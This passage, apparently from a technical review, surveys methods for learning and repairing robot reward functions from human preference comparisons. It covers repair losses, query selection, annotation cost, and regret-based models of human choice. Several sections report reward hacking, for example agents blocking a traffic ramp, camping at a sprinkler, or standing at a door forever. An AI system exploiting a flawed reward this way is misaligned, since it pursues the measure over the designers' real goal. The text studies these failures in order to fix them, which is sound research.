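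preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] over pairs where the original baseline agrees with the person + λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs where it disagrees

The preference loss makes the corrected reward fit the answers. The λ₁ term penalizes any change to the rewards of runs that the baseline ranks correctly. When the baseline ranks a pair wrongly, the λ₂ term penalizes changes to the preferred run's reward, but the program can still lower the rejected run's reward without penalty. In the corridor example, lowering the reward for cutting through by 4 adds no penalty, while raising the reward for going round by 4 adds 16λ₂.

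The bell-curve assumption behind the residual method would lead to a different answer here. If the squared penalty applied to each run's total, correcting either run alone by 4 would give a penalty of 16, but correcting one by −2 and the other by +2 would give a penalty of only 8. The scores would then be 6 for cutting through, 7 for waiting and 8 for going round, so the robot would take the detour.

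The repair loss is based on the assumption that designers usually err by overrating something, such as passing checkpoints in a race, which a robot can then repeat endlessly. The researchers point out that most known examples of reward hacking fit this pattern. But a baseline can also underrate good behaviour. If the corridor baseline penalises backing up too heavily, the right repair is to raise the score of runs that back up. The program therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ as it collects more pairs on which the baseline and the person agree, so that the person's answers count for more in later rounds.

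To test this, the researchers wrote a baseline reward for a small gardening game that wrongly penalised the robot for visiting three of the game's nine tomato plants. The method still came close to the best possible score, but it needed more comparisons than it did with an overgenerous baseline.

### What the guarantee requires

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a round of repair leaves the robot's policy unchanged, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy under the true objective. The proof uses *regret*, the return that a run gives up by taking actions other than the best ones. The argument is short:

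- The robot's policy is the best one for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and the reference policy's runs can't have less.
- The repaired reward agrees with people's answers about these runs, and people answer according to regret under the true objective.
- The robot's runs therefore have no more regret than the reference policy's runs under the true objective either.

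The policy has to stay the same because the answers are about the previous round's runs.

The assumptions are strong. Training must find the best policy for the repaired reward, and people must compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other without making a mistake. The loss function's two extra penalties must also shrink to zero. The paper's experiments did not meet these conditions because the simulated answers contained random mistakes and depended on total reward instead of regret.

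The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference policy, and the robot can get stuck. Suppose the baseline had scored waiting 5 instead of 7. After the correction of −4 to cutting through, going round has the highest score, at 6. The robot then goes round, as the reference policy does, so further comparisons show two detours and people never see the robot wait. The researchers describe a version that tries other policies when it is too uncertain, and they prove a limit on how much return it loses while learning. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. They didn't use this version in their experiments because the calculations would have been intractable.

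### Tests on rewards that invite hacking

The four test tasks all had baselines known to produce bad behaviour. Three are versions of simulations that Pan and colleagues also used.

| Task | Problem with the baseline | What the robot or program learned |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Block the ramp so that highway traffic keeps moving |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict lockdowns when infections are low |
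| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Save money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts plants as watered if they look watered | Stay at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

The experiments involved no physical robot and no people. A program sampled every answer from the Bradley-Terry model using the true reward, usually over complete runs. Each round compared every recorded run of the robot with every recorded run of the reference policy. Traffic and tomatoes had 19 runs of each, which made 361 comparisons per round. Insulin dosing took 1,521 per round and the pandemic task took 6,241, more than most designers could ask people to make.

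After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better results than any competing method in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic, repairing the reward tied with learning a whole reward from comparisons. By the end, the repair method had matched or beaten every competitor in all four tasks, and had also beaten the reference policies. These results are averages over only three training runs, but the differences were statistically significant in at least one round in every task except traffic.

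The tomato game shows that a baseline can help even when it leads to hacking. The robot should water each plant once. Without a baseline, the program had learned after 1,800 comparisons to reward standing on any square with a tomato plant, because the simulated human answers always favoured runs that visited more plants. The robot therefore found one plant and stayed there. The flawed baseline already rewarded real plants only on the first visit, so the correction only had to deal with the sprinkler.

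Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also changed parts of their method one at a time. Replacing their preference loss with the ordinary one made learning less stable and the results worse in all four tasks. One reason was that the program raised the scores of bad actions taken by the reference policy, much like the +4 for going round. Dropping just one of the two added penalties hurt the results only in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

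Replacing half of the comparisons with pairs of the robot's own runs slowed early learning in the tomato and pandemic tasks and worsened later results in insulin dosing. But in the pandemic task, the mixture eventually did better than comparisons with the reference policy alone. This fits the corridor example, in which a robot that has learned to go round needs to see something other than a detour.

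The quality of the reference policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with random weights worked about as well as the ones based on demonstrations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that what matters is how many different situations and actions the policy covers. A randomly moving robot may be good enough in a simulator, but nobody should run one in a corridor full of people to collect comparisons. Using a random reference policy also makes the guarantee nearly worthless, because the trained robot is only guaranteed to do at least as well as one that moves randomly.

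A repaired reward can also fail later, when a policy is trained on it for longer. The researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The results were as good or better in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. Longer training presumably led the policy to behaviour that no comparison had covered, where the reward was still wrong. The researchers advise using the same amount of training as during the repair. An engineer who later gives the corridor robot more training or a larger network should therefore collect new comparisons.

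### Why the residual method did well in one place and badly in the other

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the residual method on their four tasks, and it did poorly. They examined the tomato game to find out why. The baseline sent the robot to the sprinkler, past three plants. In the comparisons, runs that visited more of these three plants were always preferred, so the program raised the reward for that part of the grid, and the next policy went there again. The robot never visited the plants in the top half of the grid, so the simulated human answers never covered them.

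In the manipulation tasks, a typical baseline brought the arm to the object. Some runs then got further than others, and the answers could show how to continue from there. The researchers suspect this is why the method worked so well for Cao and colleagues. Their ablations support this explanation. When they gave the residual method the repair loss but kept its own way of choosing pairs, it still needed more comparisons than the full repair method in every task except traffic.

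The reversed baseline is harder to explain this way, because the robot still learned even though the baseline sends the arm away from the button. It may have learned because Cao and colleagues choose pairs from all the robot's stored experience, including its early, nearly random movements. In the tests on reward hacking, by contrast, the residual method compared runs of the latest policy. The two versions also used different learning algorithms, so the poor results in those tests may be partly due to the new set-up. In practice, designers should check that the clips shown to people include some behaviour that the baseline discourages.

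### Correcting the baseline or trading it off

Both approaches train the robot on the sum of a baseline reward and a term learned from people's answers. Marta and colleagues fit the preference reward to the answers by itself and add it to the baseline afterwards, while the correction methods fit the whole sum to the answers.

Suppose 88.1% of people's answers favour going round over cutting through. A preference reward fitted alone will score going round 2 points higher, but the baseline scores it 2 points lower. If the two are added with equal weights, they cancel out, and the robot has no reason to prefer going round. A correction has to make its sum with the baseline fit the answers, so it will score going round 4 points higher. Adding the baseline then leaves going round 2 points ahead.

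With the weighted trade-off, the designer could raise the preference weight above 0.5. At 0.6, going round scores 0.4 higher. But the +10 for reaching the door then counts for only 4, and every other correct part of the baseline shrinks by the same proportion. The correction can instead leave those parts unchanged.

However, this assumes that people consider everything that matters when they compare two runs. If they can't see how late the parcel will be or how much battery the robot uses, they may prefer a slow and wasteful run because it looks considerate. A correction fitted to these preferences will cancel the baseline's legitimate penalties for delay and energy. A trade-off keeps the baseline as a separate objective, so those penalties retain whatever weight the designer gives them.

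A trade-off is therefore suitable when the baseline correctly rewards what it measures but leaves things out. It fails when the baseline rewards something people don't want, because any weight on the baseline also rewards that behaviour. A correction can remove this error if people see both the bad behaviour and an alternative, and the limits on the correction are wide enough.

Because a correction becomes part of a single reward, it also leaves people no separate weight to adjust when a delivery is urgent. A designer could avoid this by first repairing the baseline and then keeping separate weights for the things whose importance changes between deliveries.

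Neither approach makes the robot cautious in unfamiliar situations, as inverse reward design does. When the robot first encounters a person on a ladder, the learned network still outputs a number, and the robot acts on it as if it were as reliable as any other.

A few comparisons with a reference policy can help a designer choose an approach. If people often prefer a mediocre old controller's runs to the newly trained robot's, the baseline probably rewards something they dislike and needs a correction. If they prefer the new robot but find it a little abrupt, the baseline may need only a counterweight.

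## How much human attention is needed, and how can it be saved?

Someone has to watch the clips and give their preferences, whether the designer weighs those preferences against the baseline or uses them to correct it. Collecting preferences replaces part of the work of reward engineering, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than the work it replaces or leads to a better robot.

### What the answers cost

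Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) say in *FLoRA* that robotics preference datasets usually contain a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons. Simulated benchmarks can use far more, such as the 2,500 to 50,000 scripted answers in PEBBLE's robot-arm tasks. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need just over an hour to give 400 answers and about 14 hours to give 5,000.

Ten seconds is only an assumption. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for clips of one or two seconds. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), online participants spent about 25 minutes on 20 queries, or 75 seconds per answer. The 25 minutes included a tutorial and a survey, and half the participants could also explain their choices in writing.

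| Answers | At 4 seconds | At 10 seconds | At 75 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2 hours |
| 400 | 27 minutes | 1.1 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 5,000 | 5.6 hours | 13.9 hours | 104 hours |

The human attention that reward engineering needs is harder to estimate. Booth and colleagues gave people an hour to choose four numbers, and many of the results still failed in a slightly different layout. One training run took Soualhi and colleagues about two hours, so trying seven rewards in a row would also take 14 hours, although an engineer could do other work for most of that time.

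Giving 5,000 answers doesn't obviously take less time than writing the reward. The advantage is that the people answering need no training in reinforcement learning and can judge things that an engineer can't write down. But the engineer still has to write the baseline, build the interface and decide how strongly the answers can change the reward. If the robot later gets a new task, people may have to start again.

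### Choosing which pairs to show

A baseline reward or a better choice of clips can reduce the number of answers needed. Christiano and colleagues favoured pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward network disagreed. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks.

*S-EPOA* (2024) suggests a reason. Suppose each copy estimates a segment's return correctly except for a random error. The copies then disagree most about segments whose true returns are almost equal. If P is the true probability that a person prefers the first segment, the variance of the copies' predictions is roughly proportional to [P(1 − P)]². This is 0.0625 for two equally good segments and 0.011 for two whose returns differ by 2, so the program strongly favours the equal pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person's answer to the equal pair is a coin toss,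 while 88% of answers to the other pair would be right. (Early in training, the copies may disagree for a better reason, because they have seen nothing like the behaviour in the clips.)

Another score is the expected information gain, which *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes as an alternative to disagreement. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies it to runs that are already on file, so the robot doesn't have to drive again. With several copies of the network, the program can estimate it as

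gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each copy's prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If half the copies give the first segment a 95% chance and half give it 5%, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, because the answer will show which half is probably wrong. If every copy predicts 50%, the gain is 0.

Training several copies of the network takes computing time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to track uncertainty with less computation. The program finds a few directions in which the network's weights moved during early training, keeps a probability distribution over those directions only, and updates it after every answer.

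None of these scores guarantees that people will find the clips easy to compare. *SENIOR* (2025) therefore selects pairs in which the robot moves in clearly different ways.

VARIQuery, a method from KTH, selects varied segments to show people. Holk (2025) explains in *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each segment into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the segment. Similar segments get similar numbers, so the program can sort them into clusters and pick from different ones. Random pairing would seldom show the rare run in which the corridor robot waits for the talkers, but if that run has its own cluster, the program can show it straight away. This depends on what the compression preserves. If the clusters reflect only speed and direction, the program may group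 a polite pause with every other kind of stop.

A program can also save attention by asking only when the answer matters. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) first train a robot for many possible preferences. While the robot works, the program estimates how much an answer would improve the robot's next action, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a threshold.

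Suppose waiting is worth 10 if the two people in the corridor mind being interrupted and 4 if they don't, while driving through is worth 2 if they mind and 8 if they don't. If the robot estimates a 50% chance that they mind, it waits, for an average of 7. A reliable answer would raise the average to 9, so asking is worth 2. If the robot estimates a 95% chance that they mind, asking is worth only 0.2. A robot that asks only when the expected gain is at least 1 would therefore ask only in the first case.

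In simulated driving with a simulated expert, this method got better results than two simpler ones while asking fewer questions. People in an online study also preferred its questions and its driving, and Myers and colleagues ran it on a physical robot arm. The method requires the person's preference to resemble one the robot has trained for, and someone must be available to answer immediately. In the corridor, asking the question could itself interrupt the conversation.

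### Getting more from each answer

SEQUEL, also from KTH, creates more labelled pairs without asking anyone. If a person prefers segment A to segment B, the program takes the autoencoder's numbers for both, moves each list slightly towards the other, and turns the results back into segments. It assumes that the person would still prefer the one closer to A. With a shift of 10%, for example, the new pair is

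A′ = 0.9A + 0.1B and B′ = 0.1A + 0.9B

This should help the reward network generalise when quality changes gradually, as it does with speed. It is riskier when a small change makes a large difference, as when the robot stops between the talkers instead of just before them. A wrong answer also produces more wrong pairs. *SURF* (2022), an earlier method, likewise combines altered copies of labelled data with semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled pairs.

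Generated pairs don't include a person's reason for choosing a clip. With POLITE, people mark the good and bad parts of a trajectory, which Holk calls highlights. If someone marks the moment when the robot crosses between the talkers as bad, training can lower the reward for that moment instead of for the whole approach. This addresses the credit assignment problem directly, but marking a clip takes more effort than choosing one.

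PREDILECT gets the highlights from a written explanation. A language model takes the person's text and a list of features, such as speed and distance to people, and identifies which features the person mentioned, whether they approved, and whether the value was high or low. A program then finds the matching part of the preferred clip. If someone liked that the robot kept its distance, the program marks the part where the robot was furthest from people, and training raises the learned reward there.

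Holk and colleagues first tested this with a scripted teacher that gave a wrong answer 10% of the time. In two simulated tasks, running and reaching with an arm, 200 answers with explanations led to faster learning than 400 without. But the scripted explanations referred to forward speed in the running task and distance to the target in the reaching task, which make up most of the hidden rewards. Real people's explanations would rarely match the reward formula so closely.

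The researchers also recruited 43 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. The participants judged a simulated Pepper robot moving among three people. One group of 20 gave 400 ordinary answers, and another group of 20 gave 400 answers with optional explanations. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them. This shows a better result from the same number of answers, but it doesn't show that half as many answers would have been enough to get the same result.

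Explanations also take time to write. If a comparison takes ten seconds and an explanation another fifteen, 200 comparisons with explanations take 83 minutes, while 400 without them take 67. Participants explained about 61% of their choices. The language model, GPT-4, identified the features correctly about 86% of the time, but 11.5% of the features it reported were not in the person's text. It could also choose only from the researchers' list of features, so if the list had no entry for conversations, it might interpret "it drove between two people who were talking" as a remark about distance.

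### Reusing what people have already taught

A robot that already has a good learned reward may need only a small change. For example, it may follow a person well but now need to stay on the person's right. FLoRA is for such cases. Simply continuing to train the reward network on a few hundred new answers can damage what it has already learned. In one simulated task, the researchers used 200 scripted answers to teach an arm to close a drawer from the right. The retrained network gave a high reward only to a narrow range of positions, and a robot trained on it might push the table instead of the drawer. They call this damage *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

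FLoRA leaves the original weights ψ₀ unchanged and adds the product of two small tables of numbers:

new weights = ψ₀ + BA

For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, retraining changes 65,536 numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, FLoRA trains only 8,192. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged at first. The original reward stays fixed, as it does with the correction term of Cao and colleagues. Keeping A and B small limits how complicated the change to the reward can be, but doesn't limit how large it can be.

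Marta and colleagues tested FLoRA on six simulated tasks with 20 to 400 answers from a scripted teacher. It outperformed full retraining on the original task in all 12 comparisons. But with the smaller number of answers tested for each task, it followed the new preference less well than full retraining in three of the six tasks. A method that protects old behaviour can be slow to learn new behaviour, so the number of answers it needs depends on how much old behaviour the designer wants to keep and how much new behaviour they want to add.

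The researchers also used two physical robots. A four-legged Spot robot trained with FLoRA followed a person successfully in 65% of 20 runs, and its collision avoidance had to intervene in 10%. With SURF, the figures were 75% and 40%, and with full retraining they were 10% and 20%. A Franka arm pushed a drawer further and more slowly with FLoRA than with the other methods, but never closed it. A scripted teacher answered the queries for both robots. The researchers noticed no difference when they answered the queries themselves, but this is weak evidence about people who don't know what the robot is supposed to learn.

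Answers from one task can also help with another. PrefO2O describes each comparison by the difference between two compressed trajectories. For a new task, it looks for earlier comparisons with similar differences and copies their answers. It gives a copied answer less weight if the matching comparisons have conflicting answers or the new pair is unlike earlier ones. It also starts from the reward network it learned on the earlier tasks.

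*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 answers from graduate students and staff on each earlier task, usually for two or three such tasks, and none on the new task. In simulation, the method matched or beat learning from scripted answers on the new task itself. Success fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the earlier answers concerned a different kind of robot. On a physical Kinova arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 out of 10 attempts and picked up and placed an object in 6 out of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an older transfer method.

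People still have to give the 200 or 300 earlier answers. For a single new task, they might as well answer about that task directly, but if ten tasks reuse 300 answers, that averages 30 per task. The tasks also have to be related. Comparisons of robot arms, for example, would not teach the corridor robot about conversations. Wang and colleagues found that the transferred preferences mostly concerned approaching the target, taking a direct path and moving smoothly. They acknowledge that transfer remains an open problem when a new task depends on something absent from the earlier ones.

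### Several judgements from one pair

People can find it hard to choose the better of two runs overall when one is fast and the other is careful. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets them compare the runs on several dimensions, such as speed and hygiene. One network learns a score for each dimension, using the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the dimension's name as an extra input. The policy then learns to imitate recorded runs, with their scores as input. A user can then ask for high scores on the dimensions that matter, and change the request without retraining the robot.

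People gave the answers for four tasks on a physical Franka arm. The table shows how often each method succeeded in 20 attempts per task. For the third column, people watched about three to six times as many pairs as for the first two, so that the overall choice would have a similar number of answers.

| Task | Several dimensions | Overall choice, same pairs | Overall choice, more pairs | Imitating demonstrations and successful runs |
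|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |

The cube task favours the new method because the researchers designed it to test whether users could redirect the robot. Even excluding that task, the new method's success rate averages 73%, compared with about 40% for the best alternative.

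This study also measured people's time, so its evidence of a saving is unusually good. On average, people made each judgement 1.85 times as fast as an ordinary comparison, because they could make several after watching a pair once. For the toast task, they gave about 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, or five per pair. If the average speed-up applies to that task, these judgements took as long as roughly 800 ordinary comparisons, yet they led to much better results than 1,492 ordinary comparisons did.

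People named their own dimensions in the toast task, but the researchers chose them beforehand in the other three physical tasks. The toast labels included 41 different names, and the policy used five dimensions, so a person or program had to decide which to keep. The user must also decide which scores to request, much like choosing weights. For the corridor, separate answers about speed and politeness would at least let the designer see that people dislike a run because it is rude, even if they rate it as quick.

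### Interventions and corrections

People who supervise a robot often take over when it is about to do something wrong. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the one the robot had proposed. Training moves the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's. The robot also earns a baseline reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

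A separate network, the gate, controls how strongly each takeover affects training. The gate's target is

σ(estimated return of the person's action − estimated return of the policy's current action)

If the person's action looks better by 2, the target is 0.88. Once the policy's own action looks better by 2, the target falls to 0.12, so an old correction does not stop the robot from improving on it.

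The researchers trained a physical Franka arm with help from a human operator. Working alone afterwards, the arm rang a bell in 100% of attempts, pushed a ball successfully in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best competing methods had success rates of 100%, 46% and 66% on the same tasks. When the researchers trained the arm without reinforcement learning from the task reward, its success with the bell fell to 34%. This supports keeping a baseline reward alongside people's preferences.

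Mo and colleagues also tested less precise help with the sandbag, where the operator moved the arm to a safe area instead of close to the right path. Their method's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a competing method that imitates the operator more directly fell from 66% to 30%. People can therefore help without demonstrating the task well, although the robot started with a few successful demonstrations.

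Operators needed to take over less often as training went on, but the number of takeovers is a poor measure of attention. An operator who watches for an hour and intervenes ten times has still spent an hour watching. The method saves the most attention when someone has to supervise the robot anyway, as with a new machine that could damage something.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also uses what happened before the takeover. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a physical Kinova arm. The program ranks the corrected path above the path the robot had planned, comparing the two at 30 matching points. It also assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse before the person stepped in, so it ranks each moment before the takeover above the next.

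Comparing the paths point by point was especially useful for working out where the person wanted the object to go. Assuming a steady decline was better for predicting when a person would intervene, with an average error of about a second. The combined method also worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data. But Wang did not train a robot policy on the result, so the study doesn't show that people would correct the robot less often.

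One correction can produce dozens of comparisons this way. If the robot records ten steps a second, the five seconds before a takeover alone give 49. All 49 come from one decision to step in, so they are not separate judgements. They may also be wrong. Someone might stop the corridor robot because a colleague has suddenly come out of an office, even though nothing was wrong with how it drove until then.

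### Counting minutes instead of answers

A scripted teacher can answer 5,000 queries almost instantly, so experiments with one count answers rather than the time people would need. They also leave out boredom, the difficulty of some comparisons and the effort of explaining a choice. A method that halves the number of scripted answers may save people no time if it selects harder pairs or asks for more detail. AI models that label clips can reduce human time further, but people still have to check the quality of the labels.

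A fair test for the corridor robot would assign a different method to each of several similar groups of office workers and give each group an hour, including any time spent on instructions or supervision. Other people who don't know which method produced which robot could then compare the results. An engineer should also get an hour to improve the hand-written reward, since that is the work the office workers' answers are supposed to replace.

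## Do people's answers mean what the method assumes?

An hour of people's answers helps only if the program interprets them correctly. To learn a reward from choices, the program needs a model of how people choose, and this model can be wrong in the same way as a hand-written reward. Collecting more answers partly cancels out random mistakes, which sharply reduced success in the button-pressing tests, but it doesn't correct for a wrong model, because the program then misreads every answer in the same direction.

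### Two ways to judge a clip

The usual Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people compare the reward the robot collects within each clip, which researchers call the *partial return*. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. This shortfall is the clip's regret. If V*(s) is the best return available from state s, and every action has a predictable result, then

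regret = V*(start) − (reward within the clip + V*(end))

The chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 becomes σ(regret₂ − regret₁), so the clip with less regret usually wins.

The two models can predict opposite answers. Suppose the corridor robot starts fifteen metres from the door, and the true objective gives 1 for each metre of progress, −1 for each metre of retreat, 10 for arriving and −6 for interrupting the two people talking. Without discounting, the best plan is to take the side passage, which earns 15 + 10 = 25. In one clip, the robot drives four metres straight at the talkers, and the clip ends when it is too close to stop. In the other, it backs up one metre to reach the side passage.

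| Clip | Reward within the clip | Best return afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the talkers | 4 | 11 + 10 − 6 = 15 | 25 − 19 = 6 |
| Backs up to the side passage | −1 | 16 + 10 = 26 | 25 − 25 = 0 |

The partial-return model gives a 99.3% chance that a person prefers the clip in which the robot drives at the talkers. The regret model gives a 99.8% chance that they prefer the clip in which it backs up. Most people would probably choose backing up, because they can see what is about to happen in the other clip.

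The models also treat luck differently. If the robot cuts a blind corner at full speed and happens to meet nobody, its partial return is high, but so is its regret, because cutting the corner was a bad decision.

### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses 1 or 2 on most moves. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

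The regret model predicted people's answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model assigned a probability of roughly 57% to the choices people actually made, and the partial-return model roughly 54%. Neither is very accurate, perhaps because the researchers designed the game so that bad driving was obvious but the best route was not.

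The difference mattered more when the program learned a reward from the answers. The regret model led to near-perfect driving more often with about 18 to 90 answers, and both models always did with about 180 or more. But this comparison favors the partial-return model, because the researchers collected extra pairs just to help it. Without those pairs, that model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

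They also proved that unlimited regret-based answers always lead to a reward whose best policies are correct. Only the best actions have zero regret, so the clips that people rank highest show which actions are best in every state. This works even if people never make mistakes, and it solves the problem of the undetermined constant. If adding a constant to the reward makes the robot avoid the door, it also changes which clips have zero regret, so the new reward no longer fits the answers.

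The regret model is harder to use because it requires calculating the best possible return under a reward that is still being learned and changes at every update. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a set of policies prepared beforehand, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for a robot with cameras. Their participants also knew the value of every outcome, so the experiment shows how people turn known values into choices. People in the corridor have no such values for interruptions.

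### What the program learns if it reads regret as reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that the usual method has worked so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation. When people answer according to regret and the program assumes partial return, the network learns the *optimal advantage* of each action instead of its reward:

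A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. In the corridor, backing up to the side passage gets 0, and the step that commits the robot to the gap between the talkers gets −6.

Training on the exact advantage does no harm. In every state, the highest advantage of any action is 0, so the robot does best by always choosing the right action. The advantage equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential, so adding a baseline to the advantage leads to the same best policy as adding it to the true reward. Training on the advantage can also speed up learning, because the robot can tell from the value at each step whether its action was right.

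But a network only learns an approximation, and small errors can add up. If the learned values around some loop sum to slightly more than 0, a robot that does not discount later rewards can gain reward forever by repeating that loop. If they sum to less than 0 around every loop, the robot will try to end the run, even in a task where it should keep going.

To see how much this matters, the researchers ran 1,080 tests on small grids with simulated answers. They compared training on the learned values as a reward with taking the action with the highest learned value. The two approaches gave different results in 75 tests, and the loop sums correctly predicted the better one in 73 of them.

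Taking the highest-valued action is simpler and avoids the loops, but it doesn't work if the designer wants to add a baseline reward. That reward has effects beyond the current step, so the robot still has to train on the sum.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people, researchers can try to get answers that fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same delivery game. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards partial return or regret, and tried several ways of steering:

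- showing each clip's partial return or regret on the screen
- teaching people to calculate one of these and to base their answers on it
- teaching them in the delivery game, then asking about a different game set in space
- changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows whether the answers fitted the intended model better than the control group's answers did.

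| Method | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | 10 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Different question | 9 | Slightly | Not statistically significant |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, since a designer who could calculate them would already have the reward. Training people is more practical, but in the two-game experiment, those who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate and were less confident in their calculations than those who had learned to calculate partial return.

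Changing the question takes almost no effort, but the effect is small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleporting, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third model, which counts lucky outcomes, but the only significant shift was towards the regret model.

Answers that fit the model better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. For example, people trained to use partial return in the original game followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers were comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to the limits of the partial-return model itself, which remain even when people follow it.

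The samples were small, and many people failed the checks on whether they understood the game. The researchers discarded data from 33 of 60 people in the test of different questions and from 19 of 49 in the same-game training test. In the training test, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

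Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people express their preferences, but not the preferences themselves. They are responding to the objection that a robot should adapt to people, whereas this method trains people to suit an algorithm. A doctor who asks a patient to rate pain from 0 to 10 similarly teaches the patient a way of answering without changing the pain.

The reply works well for the delivery game, because the researchers had told everyone what each outcome was worth. It is less convincing for the corridor, where people may not have settled views about robots before someone asks. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context. If an office worker has no settled view about interruptions, teaching them how to compare clips may help create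 one.

Some participants also disagreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (never agreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in the original game rated the partial-return rule 4.2 on average and the regret rule 6.3. Steering people towards regret seems easier to defend because regret is closer to how they already judge. Designers who steer people towards partial return should at least tell them that the program will count only what happens within the clip.

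### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show why she made it. If she likes the taste of vegetables, a helpful assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

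Their mathematical example has three states, which could describe a delivery robot. The robot waits at a depot for an average of 100 steps until a parcel arrives. It then spends one step at the recipient's door, where it gets a reward of −1 for blocking the doorway, and one step handing over the parcel, for a reward of 100. Ignoring travel time, each delivery takes an average of 102 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

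People will prefer clips in which the robot reaches the door, because a delivery usually follows. Suppose the program therefore learns a reward of 5 for being at the door, instead of the true −1. A full delivery then earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but standing at the door earns 5 per step, so the robot learns to stand there forever with the parcel. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

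Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can leave the robot stuck at the door. Suppose the learned reward mixes each state's true reward with its value, meaning the reward people expect to follow from it. However small the share of value, the robot gets stuck if the delivery is worth enough and parcels are rare enough.

They also show how comparisons can cause this confusion. If people compare single steps from the same starting point and consider what will follow, a network that scores only the state the robot reaches will learn that state's value instead of its reward.

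The exact advantage is harmless despite this, because it also depends on the action. Standing at the door for another step loses 1 in reward and another 0.97 by delaying every later delivery by a step, so its advantage is −1.97. A network that takes the robot's actions as input can learn this, provided people have compared clips in which the robot hands over the parcel with clips in which it lingers.

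Marklund and colleagues ran no new experiments, but they describe a similar case from a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. A program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly but a step toward it is easy to repeat, which is true of many delivery jobs.

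### Features that merely came along

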